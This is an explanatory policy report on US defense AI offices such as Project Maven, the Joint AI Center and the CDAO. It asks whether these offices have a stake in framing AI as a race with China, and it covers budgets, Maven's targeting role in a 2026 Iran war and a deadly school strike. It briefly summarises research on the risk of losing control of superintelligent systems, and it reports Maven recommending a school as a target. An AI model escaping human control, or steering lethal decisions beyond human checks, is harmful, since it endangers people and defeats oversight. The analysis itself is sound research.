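# Pentagon and Intelligence AI Offices and the Framing of AI as a Contest with China

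## How a government office can gain a stake in AI rivalry

Since 2017 the United States Department of Defense and the country's intelligence agencies have created a series of offices, programs and budget lines for artificial intelligence. The Pentagon began with Project Maven, an effort to have software sort through drone video. In 2018 it added a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and in 2022 it replaced that with a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, which it renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Other programs buy cheap drones in bulk, pay for computing power, or put commercial language models to military and intelligence use. Officials have justified many of them by competition with China. (The department has had a secondary name, the Department of War, since September 2025; "the Pentagon" covers both.)

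An office created to compete with China may give the people who run it a reason to describe AI as a contest. This matters because the description affects policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI regulation, argues that once policymakers treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security, they reduce choices that had several legitimate answers to a yes-or-no question about national survival, and the case against regulation becomes very hard to resist. Companies have noticed this, and when the government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025, Amazon wrote that open markets served the country's security interests as well as its economic ones.

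### Two ways to describe advanced AI

*Rivalry framing* presents advanced AI mainly as a contest between states that one side must win, while *shared-threat framing* presents it mainly as a danger that rival states face together.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects several American examples of rivalry framing. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The paper itself argues from the threat a race poses to both countries. A race could leave the United States overtaken or start a war, which are old concerns about arms races. A newer concern is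 that whoever finishes first may lose control of systems far more intelligent than people, which would endanger everyone, including the winner. The paper also argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, so American talk of a race could help start one.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. In this account, the "dominance" and "extinction" camps largely agree about how fast AI will develop and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligent system could control it. If they can, the first state to build one may gain a lasting military advantage, and coming second is a disaster. If they cannot, it hardly matters which state builds it. The "replacement" camp expects neither outcome. It predicts that AI will take over much human work,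 but that the military balance will hold and humanity will survive.

Much military AI is compatible with that last view. An officer may want better image recognition than the Chinese army has simply because officers want better equipment, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. *Frontier AI* here means the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, as distinct from narrow tools such as image recognition. Someone can treat military AI as a competition without treating frontier AI as a race, though speakers often conflate the two.

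Officials also use vocabularies other than rivalry. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words cluster together in American, European and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the American documents, "risk" had more connections than any other term, and the words most closely tied to "safety" were "robustness" and "reliability". Guo and Zhang read this as a habit of treating AI as a system to assess and optimize. Their material concerns governance and includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so it is weak evidence about defense officials. But it does mean that rivalry framing needs explaining where it appears.

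### Security as a claim, and office as a point of view

One explanation starts from the word "security", which Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* treats as a speech act, an utterance that does something, as a promise does. An official who calls a development a security problem claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it". Wæver called this move securitization and wrote that people in power can always try to use it to gain control of an issue. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter, *Securitization Theory*, traces the idea to its full form in a 1998 book by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which listed bureaucracies among the actors who can securitize an issue and held that they succeed only if an audience accepts the move. Later scholars added that practices can securitize an issue without any speech, giving the creation of specialist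 institutions as one example. On that view, founding an AI office may help to turn AI into a security matter even before its staff describe it as one.

The other explanation comes from Graham Allison, a political scientist who studied the Cuban missile crisis in a 1969 article and again in the book *Essence of Decision* (1971). Allison argued that government actions often result from bargaining among officials, and that the side each official takes depends largely on the office they hold, an idea usually shortened to "where you stand depends on where you sit".

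Later research has cast doubt on that claim. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined its internal logic and concluded that the models need "substantial reformulation". Records of American deliberations in Cold War crises do not show Defense officials recommending force more often than diplomats did. The two groups differed more in the information they brought than in the advice they gave. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, estimated how hawkish 1,134 decision makers of the period were and found that personal disposition shaped their advice. Leaders chose conflict more often as hawks came to dominate the debate. Clark, Dolan and Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, review a body of such work and find that it challenges several conventional beliefs about what bureaucracies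 do.

Much of this evidence concerns advice in a crisis, though. Allison's rule should hold better for budgets and procurement, where an office's own money is at stake. President Kennedy's first budget raised Air Force spending by about 4 percent, but the service protested because its share of total defense spending had fallen. The Air Force was acting as a *constituency*, a group whose money, authority or standing depends on a policy or on a way of describing a problem.

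### Five ways a stake can arise

An AI office can become a constituency for rivalry framing by several routes, and they need not coincide.

The most obvious way for an office to gain a stake in AI rivalry is for the order creating it to give China as the reason. The case for the office then weakens whenever the rivalry does. But not all founders give that reason. When Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven in April 2017, he cited increasingly capable adversaries in general and aimed the first task at the Islamic State.

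Budget requests give an office a stake in the rivalry more slowly. Each request competes with ships, aircraft and pay, and in practice an official defending it has to name a threat that the spending will help meet. The National Defense Strategy of 2018 put long-term competition with China and Russia first, and since then officials have been able to cite China as a threat with little explanation. Once a project becomes a program of record, with its own continuing line in the defense budget, it is harder to cancel than a pilot, partly because staff, contractors and members of Congress would lose something if it ended.

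An office's rank matters in a department as large as the Pentagon. In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this an effective demotion. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint AI Center, said troops would take the move to mean that AI "isn't a priority", while supporters expected it to connect research with battlefield use. The Defense Innovation Unit has also reported to different superiors over the years. Senior officials reportedly said that answering to the research chief had limited its influence, and Congress ordered that its director report directly to the secretary.

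An office that loses access to senior leaders has a reason to stress how urgent its subject is. But Feinberg made the change to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan, under a president who talks of winning at AI. The office therefore lost its place in the hierarchy even though the White House framed AI as a rivalry.

An office can also gain exemptions from ordinary rules when its work seems urgent, which is close to what Wæver meant by a special right. Congress lets the Pentagon sign certain research and prototype contracts, called other transaction agreements, outside most federal procurement regulations, and it has given parts of the department faster ways to hire technical staff. The contracting power is decades old and was not created for AI, but an office that relies on such exemptions would slow down if its subject came to look routine.

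Control of information is the hardest route to observe, because outsiders can rarely check classified work. Intelligence analysts and military planners produce many of the estimates of Chinese AI that the rest of the government relies on. An agency that measures a threat and also receives money to meet it has a conflict of interest, even if every analyst is honest. The Cold War findings suggest that this route may matter more than open advocacy, since in those crises officials' jobs shaped what they knew more than what they recommended. Military strength is also easier to count than political intention, so a defense office may know a great deal about Chinese drones and much less about whether Chinese leaders want a race for superintelligence.

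### How defense money moves

The figure in a headline about defense spending is usually a request. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on appropriations explains that, under the Constitution, no money leaves the Treasury without an appropriation made by law. Congress must therefore pass an appropriation before any of the requested money can be spent.

The White House budget office and the agencies draft a budget, which the president is supposed to send to Congress on the first Monday of February. The United States Studies Centre's *Trump Congress and the battle for the defence budget* says this document has historically been more a negotiating gambit or political signal than a plan of government. Congress then passes a National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy, can create or reorganize an office, and authorizes amounts, but provides no money. The Congressional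 Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the act says it has been a fairly reliable guide to how Congress will view particular programs in the appropriations bills, which provide the money. For those bills, committees hear testimony from the department and the services and divide the total among subcommittees. Members can press for particular programs along the way, according to Congressional Research Service analysts. The Pentagon can commit the funds only after an appropriation is enacted.

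Defense budget figures change as they move through Congress. For fiscal year 2026, the Senate passed an authorization bill of $914.3 billion, about $32.1 billion above the request, and the final act authorized $890.6 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The White House had objected that the Senate committee ignored defense money already granted in a separate law. The Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* reports that full-year appropriations came only after two lapses in funding and a stopgap bill.

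Some AI programs now depend on how Congress grants their money. *Discretionary funding* is granted each year through appropriations bills, while mandatory funding ordinarily flows from standing law without a yearly vote. *Mandatory funding through reconciliation* is multi-year money granted outside the annual bills by a special procedure that needs only a simple Senate majority. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) reports that the Pentagon requested $1.1 trillion in discretionary money and $350 billion in mandatory money for fiscal 2027. The yearly authorization bills do not cover the $350 billion; the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) notes that the administration assumed a separate reconciliation act would supply it. About a month before the fiscal year began on October 1, 2026, Congress had enacted neither part, and *Tracking FY 2027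 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the fate and size of the reconciliation money uncertain. An office that counts on such money has a less secure future than one with the same sum in a regular budget line, and more reason to keep arguing its case.

Intelligence spending is even harder to follow. A 2007 law requires the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the CIA, the NSA and other intelligence agencies, to publish one total for the national intelligence program after each fiscal year. The Pentagon publishes a separate total for military intelligence. Officials keep the breakdown secret because, they argue, a rival could use it to learn which collection methods were growing. Outsiders can therefore see total spending rise, but not how much of the increase went to AI.

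### From a stake to influence

Four questions bear on every one of these offices:

1. Which rival, if any, did the founders name in the founding text?
2. What was the first work aimed at?
3. What money followed, and did Congress appropriate it or merely receive a request?
4. What did the office's leaders say about frontier AI, as distinct from military AI in general?

The answers can conflict. An office's charter might name China, while the office spends its early years on truck maintenance and its leaders never mention superintelligence. Such an office would have a stake in military competition with China but almost none in a race for frontier AI.

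An office can have a clear stake in rivalry framing without having helped to spread it. If officials in these offices helped to produce the framing, they should have used it before presidents and legislators did, and there should be some evidence that those decision makers took it from them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* instead traces the framing to technology executives and investors. One of them, Marc Andreessen, argued in an essay against AI safety regulation that the greatest risk of AI is Chinese global dominance. Appointments could also explain why officials in these offices use the framing. If presidents fill an AI office with people who already see China as the main adversary, the office gives those people a platform but is not the source of their views.

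Officials may also describe AI as a contest with China because they do face one. China has a large military and its own AI programs, and a Pentagon office that plans against them is doing its job. Securitization theory is not much help here because, as Baele and Thomson explain, it studies how people come to see something as a threat and sets aside whether the threat is objectively real. The most useful evidence would come from times when an office's stake changed but the threat did not, such as when the office lost rank or gained a permanent budget line. If its leaders began to talk differently about AI at the same time, self-interest would explain the change better than China's actions would.

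## Project Maven, 2017 to 2026

Robert Work established Project Maven on April 26, 2017, by signing the Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. The only strategic reason he gave was that the department had to use AI better "to maintain advantages over increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". He did not name China or Russia. The only enemy he named was the Islamic State, the focus of the team's first task.

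Pentagon readers would have known which adversaries Work had in mind. Since 2014 he had led the Third Offset, which RAND's history of the effort (2021) described as a strategy to offset recent military advances by China and Russia with new technology. The trade publication Breaking Defense reported in 2017 that AI had become the centerpiece of that strategy. Work was therefore concerned about China before Maven, but his concern was about Chinese military power, and about Russian power too. China published a national AI strategy only in July 2017, three months after the memo, as Allen (2017) noted in an early account of Maven for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

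Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, came closer to framing AI as a rivalry with China. The journalist Katrina Manson's *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (2026) describes a 2017 draft paper in which Cukor argued that the government should help venture capitalists make money from their investments. Cukor wanted defense spending to tie the young AI industry to the United States so that it would not seek customers in China. In public Cukor was less specific, telling a conference in 2017, "We are in an AI arms race." According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the competitors in that race were the big internet companies.

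### The first version

The military had far more drone video than people to watch it. Allen reported that a single drone produced many terabytes a day, and that a team of analysts working around the clock could examine only a fraction of it. Much of their work was counting cars and people and typing the totals into a spreadsheet. Outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow, data-rich problem where no lives were at stake and an occasional failure would not be a disaster. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* quotes Work as later saying, "we picked what we considered to be the absolute least objectionable thing".

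Six people started the project under Jack Shanahan, who went on to lead the Joint AI Center. None of the six was an expert in AI. Allen put the price at about $70 million. The team's method had several steps:

1. People labeled objects by hand in more than 150,000 images, to show the software what it should find. The immediate aim was to recognize 38 classes of objects, chosen mainly for the fight against the Islamic State.
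2. The team built its own clusters of graphics processors, because the department's existing computers could not handle the training.
3. Engineers trained neural networks on the labeled images and gave early versions to analysts, whose complaints shaped the next version.
4. In use, the software marked objects in video from ScanEagle drones, and a Navy and Marine Corps tool called Minotaur placed them on a map.

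The first algorithms reached analysts in the Middle East in early December 2017, just over six months after the money arrived, whereas most defense programs take years. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that after a week the software could identify people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. That accuracy may help an analyst who is counting trucks and can correct the mistakes, but it is far too low for choosing whom to strike.

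Cukor said in 2017 that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", and hoped only that it would let one analyst do the work of two or three. Manson later reported that Cukor and his backers had intended from the outset to use AI to target people and objects, and that Cukor wanted to put barely tested systems into real wars because he believed they would improve only in use. If Manson is right, the modest task of 2017 was the first step in a much larger plan, and the public description of it was incomplete.

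### The Google protest and the China argument

In April 2018, some 3,100 employees of Google, one of the companies supplying the software, signed a letter against the work, according to Defense One's *Google's Withdrawal from Pentagon AI Project Risks US Lives, Says Work* (2018). By late June, Bloomberg (2018) put the number above 4,000. The letter said Google "should not be in the business of war". The magazine article *Google Versus the Pentagon* recounts that in May Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff the company would not seek another Maven contract. The Center for Public Integrity found from internal documents and interviews that the decision left the Pentagon "reeling".

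Work, by then out of office, answered the protesters at a conference on June 26. He said the software might lead to a strike, but it might also save 500 Americans, 500 allies or 500 innocent civilians. He also said that Google, despite its ethical objections, was indirectly helping the Chinese military through its ventures in China, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). TechSpot's *Founder of Project Maven 'alarmed' at Google's decision to walk away* reports that Google had an AI center in China and that Work said anything done there would end up with the Chinese government.

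The argument about lives did not depend on China. The argument about China shifted the dispute from the employees' objection to helping with war to the question of which country their company was helping. Other officials took up the argument about China. In March 2019 General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a Senate committee that American companies working in China gave the Chinese military an "indirect benefit", and that "indirect" might be too weak a word. IEEE Spectrum's *Pentagon Warns Silicon Valley About Aiding Chinese Military* reports that President Trump then wrote, "Google is helping China and their military, but not the U.S. Terrible!" A reader of GZERO Media argued more broadly that China would extend its lead if protests held back American AI, and the publication added that more than a few people in Washington shared the worry.

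This episode comes close to a test of whether self-interest changes how officials talk. After the project lost a supplier, Work, its founder, and the country's top general began to speak publicly about Google and China. But Work had worried about China for years, and the 2018 National Defense Strategy had made China an easy threat to cite. Officials would probably have talked more about China in 2018 and 2019 even if no Google employee had protested. The protest did give them a new reason to bring up China, which was to tell private companies that refusing military work was also taking a side.

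### Owners, contracts and the program of record

The defense intelligence staff owned Maven for about its first five years, and Cukor ran it until late 2021, according to Lawfare. Around 2022 the Pentagon began to split the work. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that most of it went to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyzes satellite and aerial images, and to the CDAO, and that the intelligence staff kept some duties.

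Maven's dates as a program of record are confusing because two things share the name. The data company Palantir said in a 2024 press release that Project Maven had moved to the NGA in 2023 and become a program of record there. Maven Smart System is Palantir's software platform, which draws on that work. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering the department to make the platform a program of record by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. He also moved its administration from the NGA to the CDAO, within 30 days according to Tom's Hardware, and put the Army in charge of the contracts.

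Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change as something Feinberg had ordered. Whether the Pentagon finished on time is unclear. The Pentagon may also move the platform again, because Feinberg asked for a plan that could put it under a new office for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's project to connect all its sensors, weapons and commanders.

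Manson writes that Palantir was on its way out of the Defense Department when it won its first Maven contract. In May 2024 the department signed a five-year contract for Maven Smart System worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the system would serve thousands of users at five of the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the department raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Both figures are limits on what the government may order, so neither shows what Palantir has received.

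Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that program-of-record status put the platform "in as permanent a position as a program can get". Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University and former naval officer, thought the change would push the services to pay for training and maintenance. But she also thought Maven had grown so fast because it had so little structure, and suspected that Palantir had wanted the new status, which would be good for business. In the part of his memo quoted in Reuters' *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*, Feinberg promised troops tools to "dominate our adversaries in all domains", a phrase that, like Work's wording nine years earlier, could apply to any enemy.

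### From drone video to strike planning

Maven Smart System still finds objects in images, now as one step in a longer process. Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, demonstrated it in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes the sequence.

The platform first gathers data from more than 150 feeds, by Manson's count. The 2026 reporting mentions satellite and drone images, radar, intelligence reports, weather and troop positions. All of it appears on one map. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says the system has replaced "six, eight, ten" others.

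The next step is target nomination, or proposing something as a target. A user clicks on an object, and the software records it as a detection and enters it into a workflow. The software can also propose targets itself and help rank them, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), while language models such as Anthropic's Claude summarize documents for it. The software then offers ways to carry out a strike, comparing the available aircraft, weapons, fuel and munitions. A person picks one, and the same system passes the task along.

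People also approve targets outside the software. Albergotti's military sources said that Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of fixed targets that American analysts have built over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers are supposed to check each target again in the day or two before a strike. One former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that it mattered greatly whether Maven only produced candidates for people to review or became the system through which commanders direct attacks. Making Maven a program of record could, in theory, lead to the latter.

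An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under a hundred to a thousand, and that language models had raised it to five thousand.

### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an Air Force lieutenant colonel, describes Maven as central to American targeting. It reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The second figure averages about 340 a day, far below the 5,000 that the NGA official had described, so the software's supply of targets probably did not limit the pace of the strikes. By July the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, had reportedly told Washington that the target list "had been mostly exhausted".

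That detail comes from *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), written nearly nine months into the war, when Iran was still attacking American forces. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. The number of targets is good evidence that Maven made the military faster, but it provides very little evidence about whether the strikes achieved their purpose.

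On the war's first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the city of Minab. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other counts are as high as about 180. Just Security reports that the weapons were Tomahawk cruise missiles, which no other country in the war is known to use. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside its perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall had separated the two by 2016.

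Accounts of AI's part in the strike disagree. A preliminary military inquiry found that Central Command officers had set the coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a *New York Times* report reprinted in the Oman Observer as *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). Albergotti's sources also blamed people. They said the base was a long-standing fixed target, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. They thought software might have prevented the strike, because an internet search or a comparison of old and new satellite images would have revealed the school.

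The Decoder later reported that an intelligence analyst had flagged the change at the site in 2019, but the note stayed in a system that did not communicate with the one used for targeting. According to CNN's sources, as relayed in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and the military ignored them for the sake of "expediency". If that platform was Maven, people overrode a correct warning from the software.

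In September 2026 a Bloomberg investigation gave AI a larger share of the blame. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that the causes included flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI (Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. In October, retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

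Outdated intelligence and overreliance on AI could both have contributed. A program working from a database that lists a school as a naval building will recommend the school, and a hurried officer may then approve it. Outdated intelligence is the best-supported cause and appears in nearly every account. The claim about overreliance on AI rests mainly on officials' descriptions of an unpublished document. It still matters for judging Maven, because people who trust a fast system may stop making the checks that would catch an error in its data.

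The Pentagon has published no findings. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the military had used Maven to identify the school as a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's office referred questions about AI to Central Command, which declined to comment, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside that command, a step that Reuters (2026) said usually makes investigators more independent. FOX 5 DC's *Iran girls school bombing* reported that he promised to share the truth "when we have it". On May 19 Cooper said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the administration had not directly accepted blame or released the results. O'Connor reported on November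 26 that the findings were still secret.

Meanwhile, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). That may be a sensible remedy if old data caused the strike, but outsiders cannot judge it without the findings. Officials have been more willing to discuss the number of strikes. At a conference in September, Stanley cited the 13,000 targets as proof of "AI at scale".

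### A program for great-power competition that grew in other wars

The war also brought Maven most of its users. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September 2026 that the number of people using the platform had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000, and linked the increase to the attack on Iran. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). CSIS's *Inside Project Maven and AI-Powered Warfare with Katrina Manson* covers the period before the Iran war, when the United States used Maven to help Ukraine against Russia. Russia was one of the two powers that the Third Offset addressed, so great-power competition played some part in Maven's growth. However, China, the power that officials cited most against Google, has never been a wartime target.

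One explanation is that using Maven against the Islamic State and Iran prepared the military for a war with China, so the original reason still holds. Work called Maven a "pathfinder", and Cukor wanted to test AI in whatever wars were available. Manson also learned of at least two secret systems, one in the air and one in the water, intended for the defense of Taiwan. They use AI targeting and could find and kill targets entirely on their own.

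The simpler explanation is that commanders wanted the software for the wars they had. Both explanations can be right, since a tool that combines intelligence on one map is useful against almost any enemy. The difference would matter if relations with China improved. A program that existed only to deter China would then struggle to justify its funding, but Maven would still have a six-figure number of users, a place in every combatant command and a contract with a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion. Its managers therefore depend less on framing AI as a contest with China than the program's origins suggest.

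Maven gives them even less reason to treat frontier AI as a race. It began in 2017 as narrow image recognition and now uses commercial language models. Its managers benefit when those models improve, but nothing in its work requires the United States to build superintelligence before China does. Maven has depended on the cooperation of private AI companies since 2017, and the Google protest showed how quickly its supporters would invoke China when one of those companies refused.

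## The Joint AI Center and the National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2022

In January 2019 Jack Shanahan moved from Project Maven to become the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). Maven had applied AI to one problem, while JAIC was supposed to spread it through the whole Defense Department.

GovAI's *JAIC* traces the idea of such a center to October 2016, nine months before China published its national AI strategy. That month, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the department's leaders, recommended a well-funded central organization for applied AI research. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, chaired the board.

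Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan, who is not related to the general, signed the center's founding memo on June 27, 2018. Inside Government Contracts' *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018) quotes the center's main goal: to speed up the delivery of AI tools, spread their effects and coordinate the department's work "to expand Joint Force advantages". The center reported to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and would coordinate any AI project costing more than $15 million a year. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that officials wanted the center to start its first large projects within 90 days and to take over Maven, but the defense intelligence staff kept Maven for several more years.

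Outside experts described an emerging AI arms race with Russia and China and said the center's coordinating role was crucial to it, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). One of them, Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA, compared China's approach to AI with the American effort to reach the moon.

The memo establishing JAIC came almost seven weeks before the president signed the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019 on August 13, 2018, although later accounts often say that Congress created the center through section 238 of that act. Section 238 required the secretary of defense to name a senior official within a year to coordinate AI work, according to Inside Global Tech's *AI Update* (2018), and to move AI into operational use. In his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Artificial Intelligence Initiatives*,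 Shanahan (2019) said the department had borrowed some of the section's wording to define the center's role. Congress and the Pentagon were evidently working on the same idea at the same time.

Aspen Digital's *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act* lists China's state-backed AI programs among the concerns behind section 238 of the act, and says the section helped to justify billions of dollars in spending by writing AI's strategic importance into law. The act passed the House by 359 votes to 54 and the Senate by 87 to 10, according to the American Institute of Physics, which described Congress as having spent several years trying to keep American forces ahead of China and other "near peer" rivals.

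### What the 2018 strategy said of China and Russia

The Pentagon sent Congress its first AI strategy in June 2018 and published a summary in February 2019. The summary singles out China and Russia for investing heavily in military AI, sometimes in ways that raise questions about human rights. It warns that their investments could erode American military advantages and "destabilize the free and open international order". It concludes that the United States and its allies must adopt AI to prevail on future battlefields.

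Axios' *The Pentagon's alluring AI pitch to Silicon Valley* (2019) said this cast Chinese intelligent weapons as an existential threat to the international order. That overstates the text, which also names Russia and is mostly about training, data, partnerships and ethics. Axios also noted that President Trump's executive order on AI, issued one day earlier, did not name China. On AI specifically, the Pentagon was therefore more willing than the White House to name the rival. But it was drawing on an existing rivalry, since the National Defense Strategy had already made China and Russia its top priorities in January 2018.

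The same summary promised "strong channels for military-to-military dialogue" and open research on AI safety to reduce the chance of misperception and accidents. It did not name the militaries the Pentagon would talk to. Still, the document that justified JAIC included a little shared-threat framing alongside a good deal about military competition.

### A small budget that was meant to shrink

*Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives the Joint AI Center's budget for its first three years. Congress gave the whole Defense Department roughly $700 billion a year in this period.

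| Fiscal year | JAIC budget | Share of about $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $89 million | 0.01% |
| 2020 | $242.5 million | 0.03% |
| 2021 | $278.2 million | 0.04% |

Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon requested $187 million for the center's research and development alone in fiscal 2022, up from $137 million the year before. By the Department of Defense's count, Congress provided $285.2 billion for military operation and maintenance in fiscal 2021, about a thousand times the center's entire budget.

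The plans behind these figures changed quickly. The Defense Information Systems Agency had taken over the center's research budget, and its *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) requested $208.8 million for fiscal 2020 and projected only $34.1 million for each of the next four years. Congress cut $25 million from the 2020 request. A year later, the agency's *Department of Defense Fiscal Year (FY) 2021 Budget Estimates* (2020) raised the 2021 figure to $132.1 million and projected an increase to $154.8 million by 2025. Officials said the extra money would speed up the delivery of algorithms to the services.

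The first projection may have been a placeholder for an office that had not finished its plans, but within about a year JAIC went from one large start-up payment to a budget line that officials expected to grow. The Pentagon justified both requests by saying that success depended on integrating AI "better than our adversaries" and by tying the center to the National Defense Strategy. An office can acquire a stake in rivalry more slowly this way, because it has to defend its budget every year.

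The Pentagon's total spending on AI was hard to determine. For fiscal 2020, FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD's Joint AI Center* reported a request of $927 million for military AI and machine learning, while Bloomberg Government's *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget* counted $4 billion in research and development. Bloomberg Government noted that the number of AI programs had grown sharply in a single year and asked whether agencies were inflating their AI spending to improve their chances of getting money. GAO later found that none of nine Pentagon AI strategies and plans fully described the resources they required, and that the department's first inventory of AI projects left out classified work. Because AI was so loosely defined, an office could gain from calling its work AI whether or not the work involved China.

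### Helicopters, wildfires and disability claims

JAIC had a staff of about 30 in December 2018. It divided its work into National Mission Initiatives, which it ran itself for the whole military, and smaller projects that the services ran with its help. Each project was supposed to produce data and tools that the next one could use.

The center began its predictive maintenance work with the Army's H-60 helicopters. Software would analyze engine and repair data to predict which parts were likely to fail, so that mechanics could replace them first. Shanahan said the center chose this project because the Army had enough data to train the algorithms, officials could measure the savings, and the secretary of defense had told the services to get more of their equipment ready for use. He wanted "early, demonstrable wins" that would persuade the rest of the department.

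The disaster relief project adapted tools from Maven for hurricanes and wildfires. Relief centers relied on maps that people drew by hand from images, which could take hours or days. The Joint AI Center wanted software to mark fire lines, floods and damaged infrastructure within minutes, and to send the results to the map that emergency workers already used. Shanahan also valued the effort as an inspiring project that companies and universities could join. That was useful in the year after the Google protest, although he did not mention the protest.

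Later plans included automating office paperwork and cutting the time needed to decide a service member's disability claim from hours to minutes. Shanahan said the services were also discussing AI for suicide prevention and talent management.

These projects had little to do with China. Better helicopter maintenance would be as useful in Afghanistan as in a war with China, and a wildfire map would be useful in neither. The closest early connection was a cybersecurity project. When a congressman asked in December 2018 how the Pentagon would protect its AI from Chinese spies, Deasy answered that AI could spot unusual patterns on military networks and help stop data theft by "folks like the Chinese".

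Shanahan told the Senate in March 2019 that a project "much more oriented" toward fighting peer and near-peer competitors would follow in fiscal 2020. This became the Joint Warfighting initiative, which was to combine operational and intelligence data so that software could help find, track and target enemy forces. The center therefore took about two years to reach the purpose its budget requests emphasized. The delay may reflect caution, since a new office can learn more safely on engines than on weapons. Still, JAIC's managers used rivalry to justify the center long before much of its work involved competing with rivals.

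### What the directors said about an arms race

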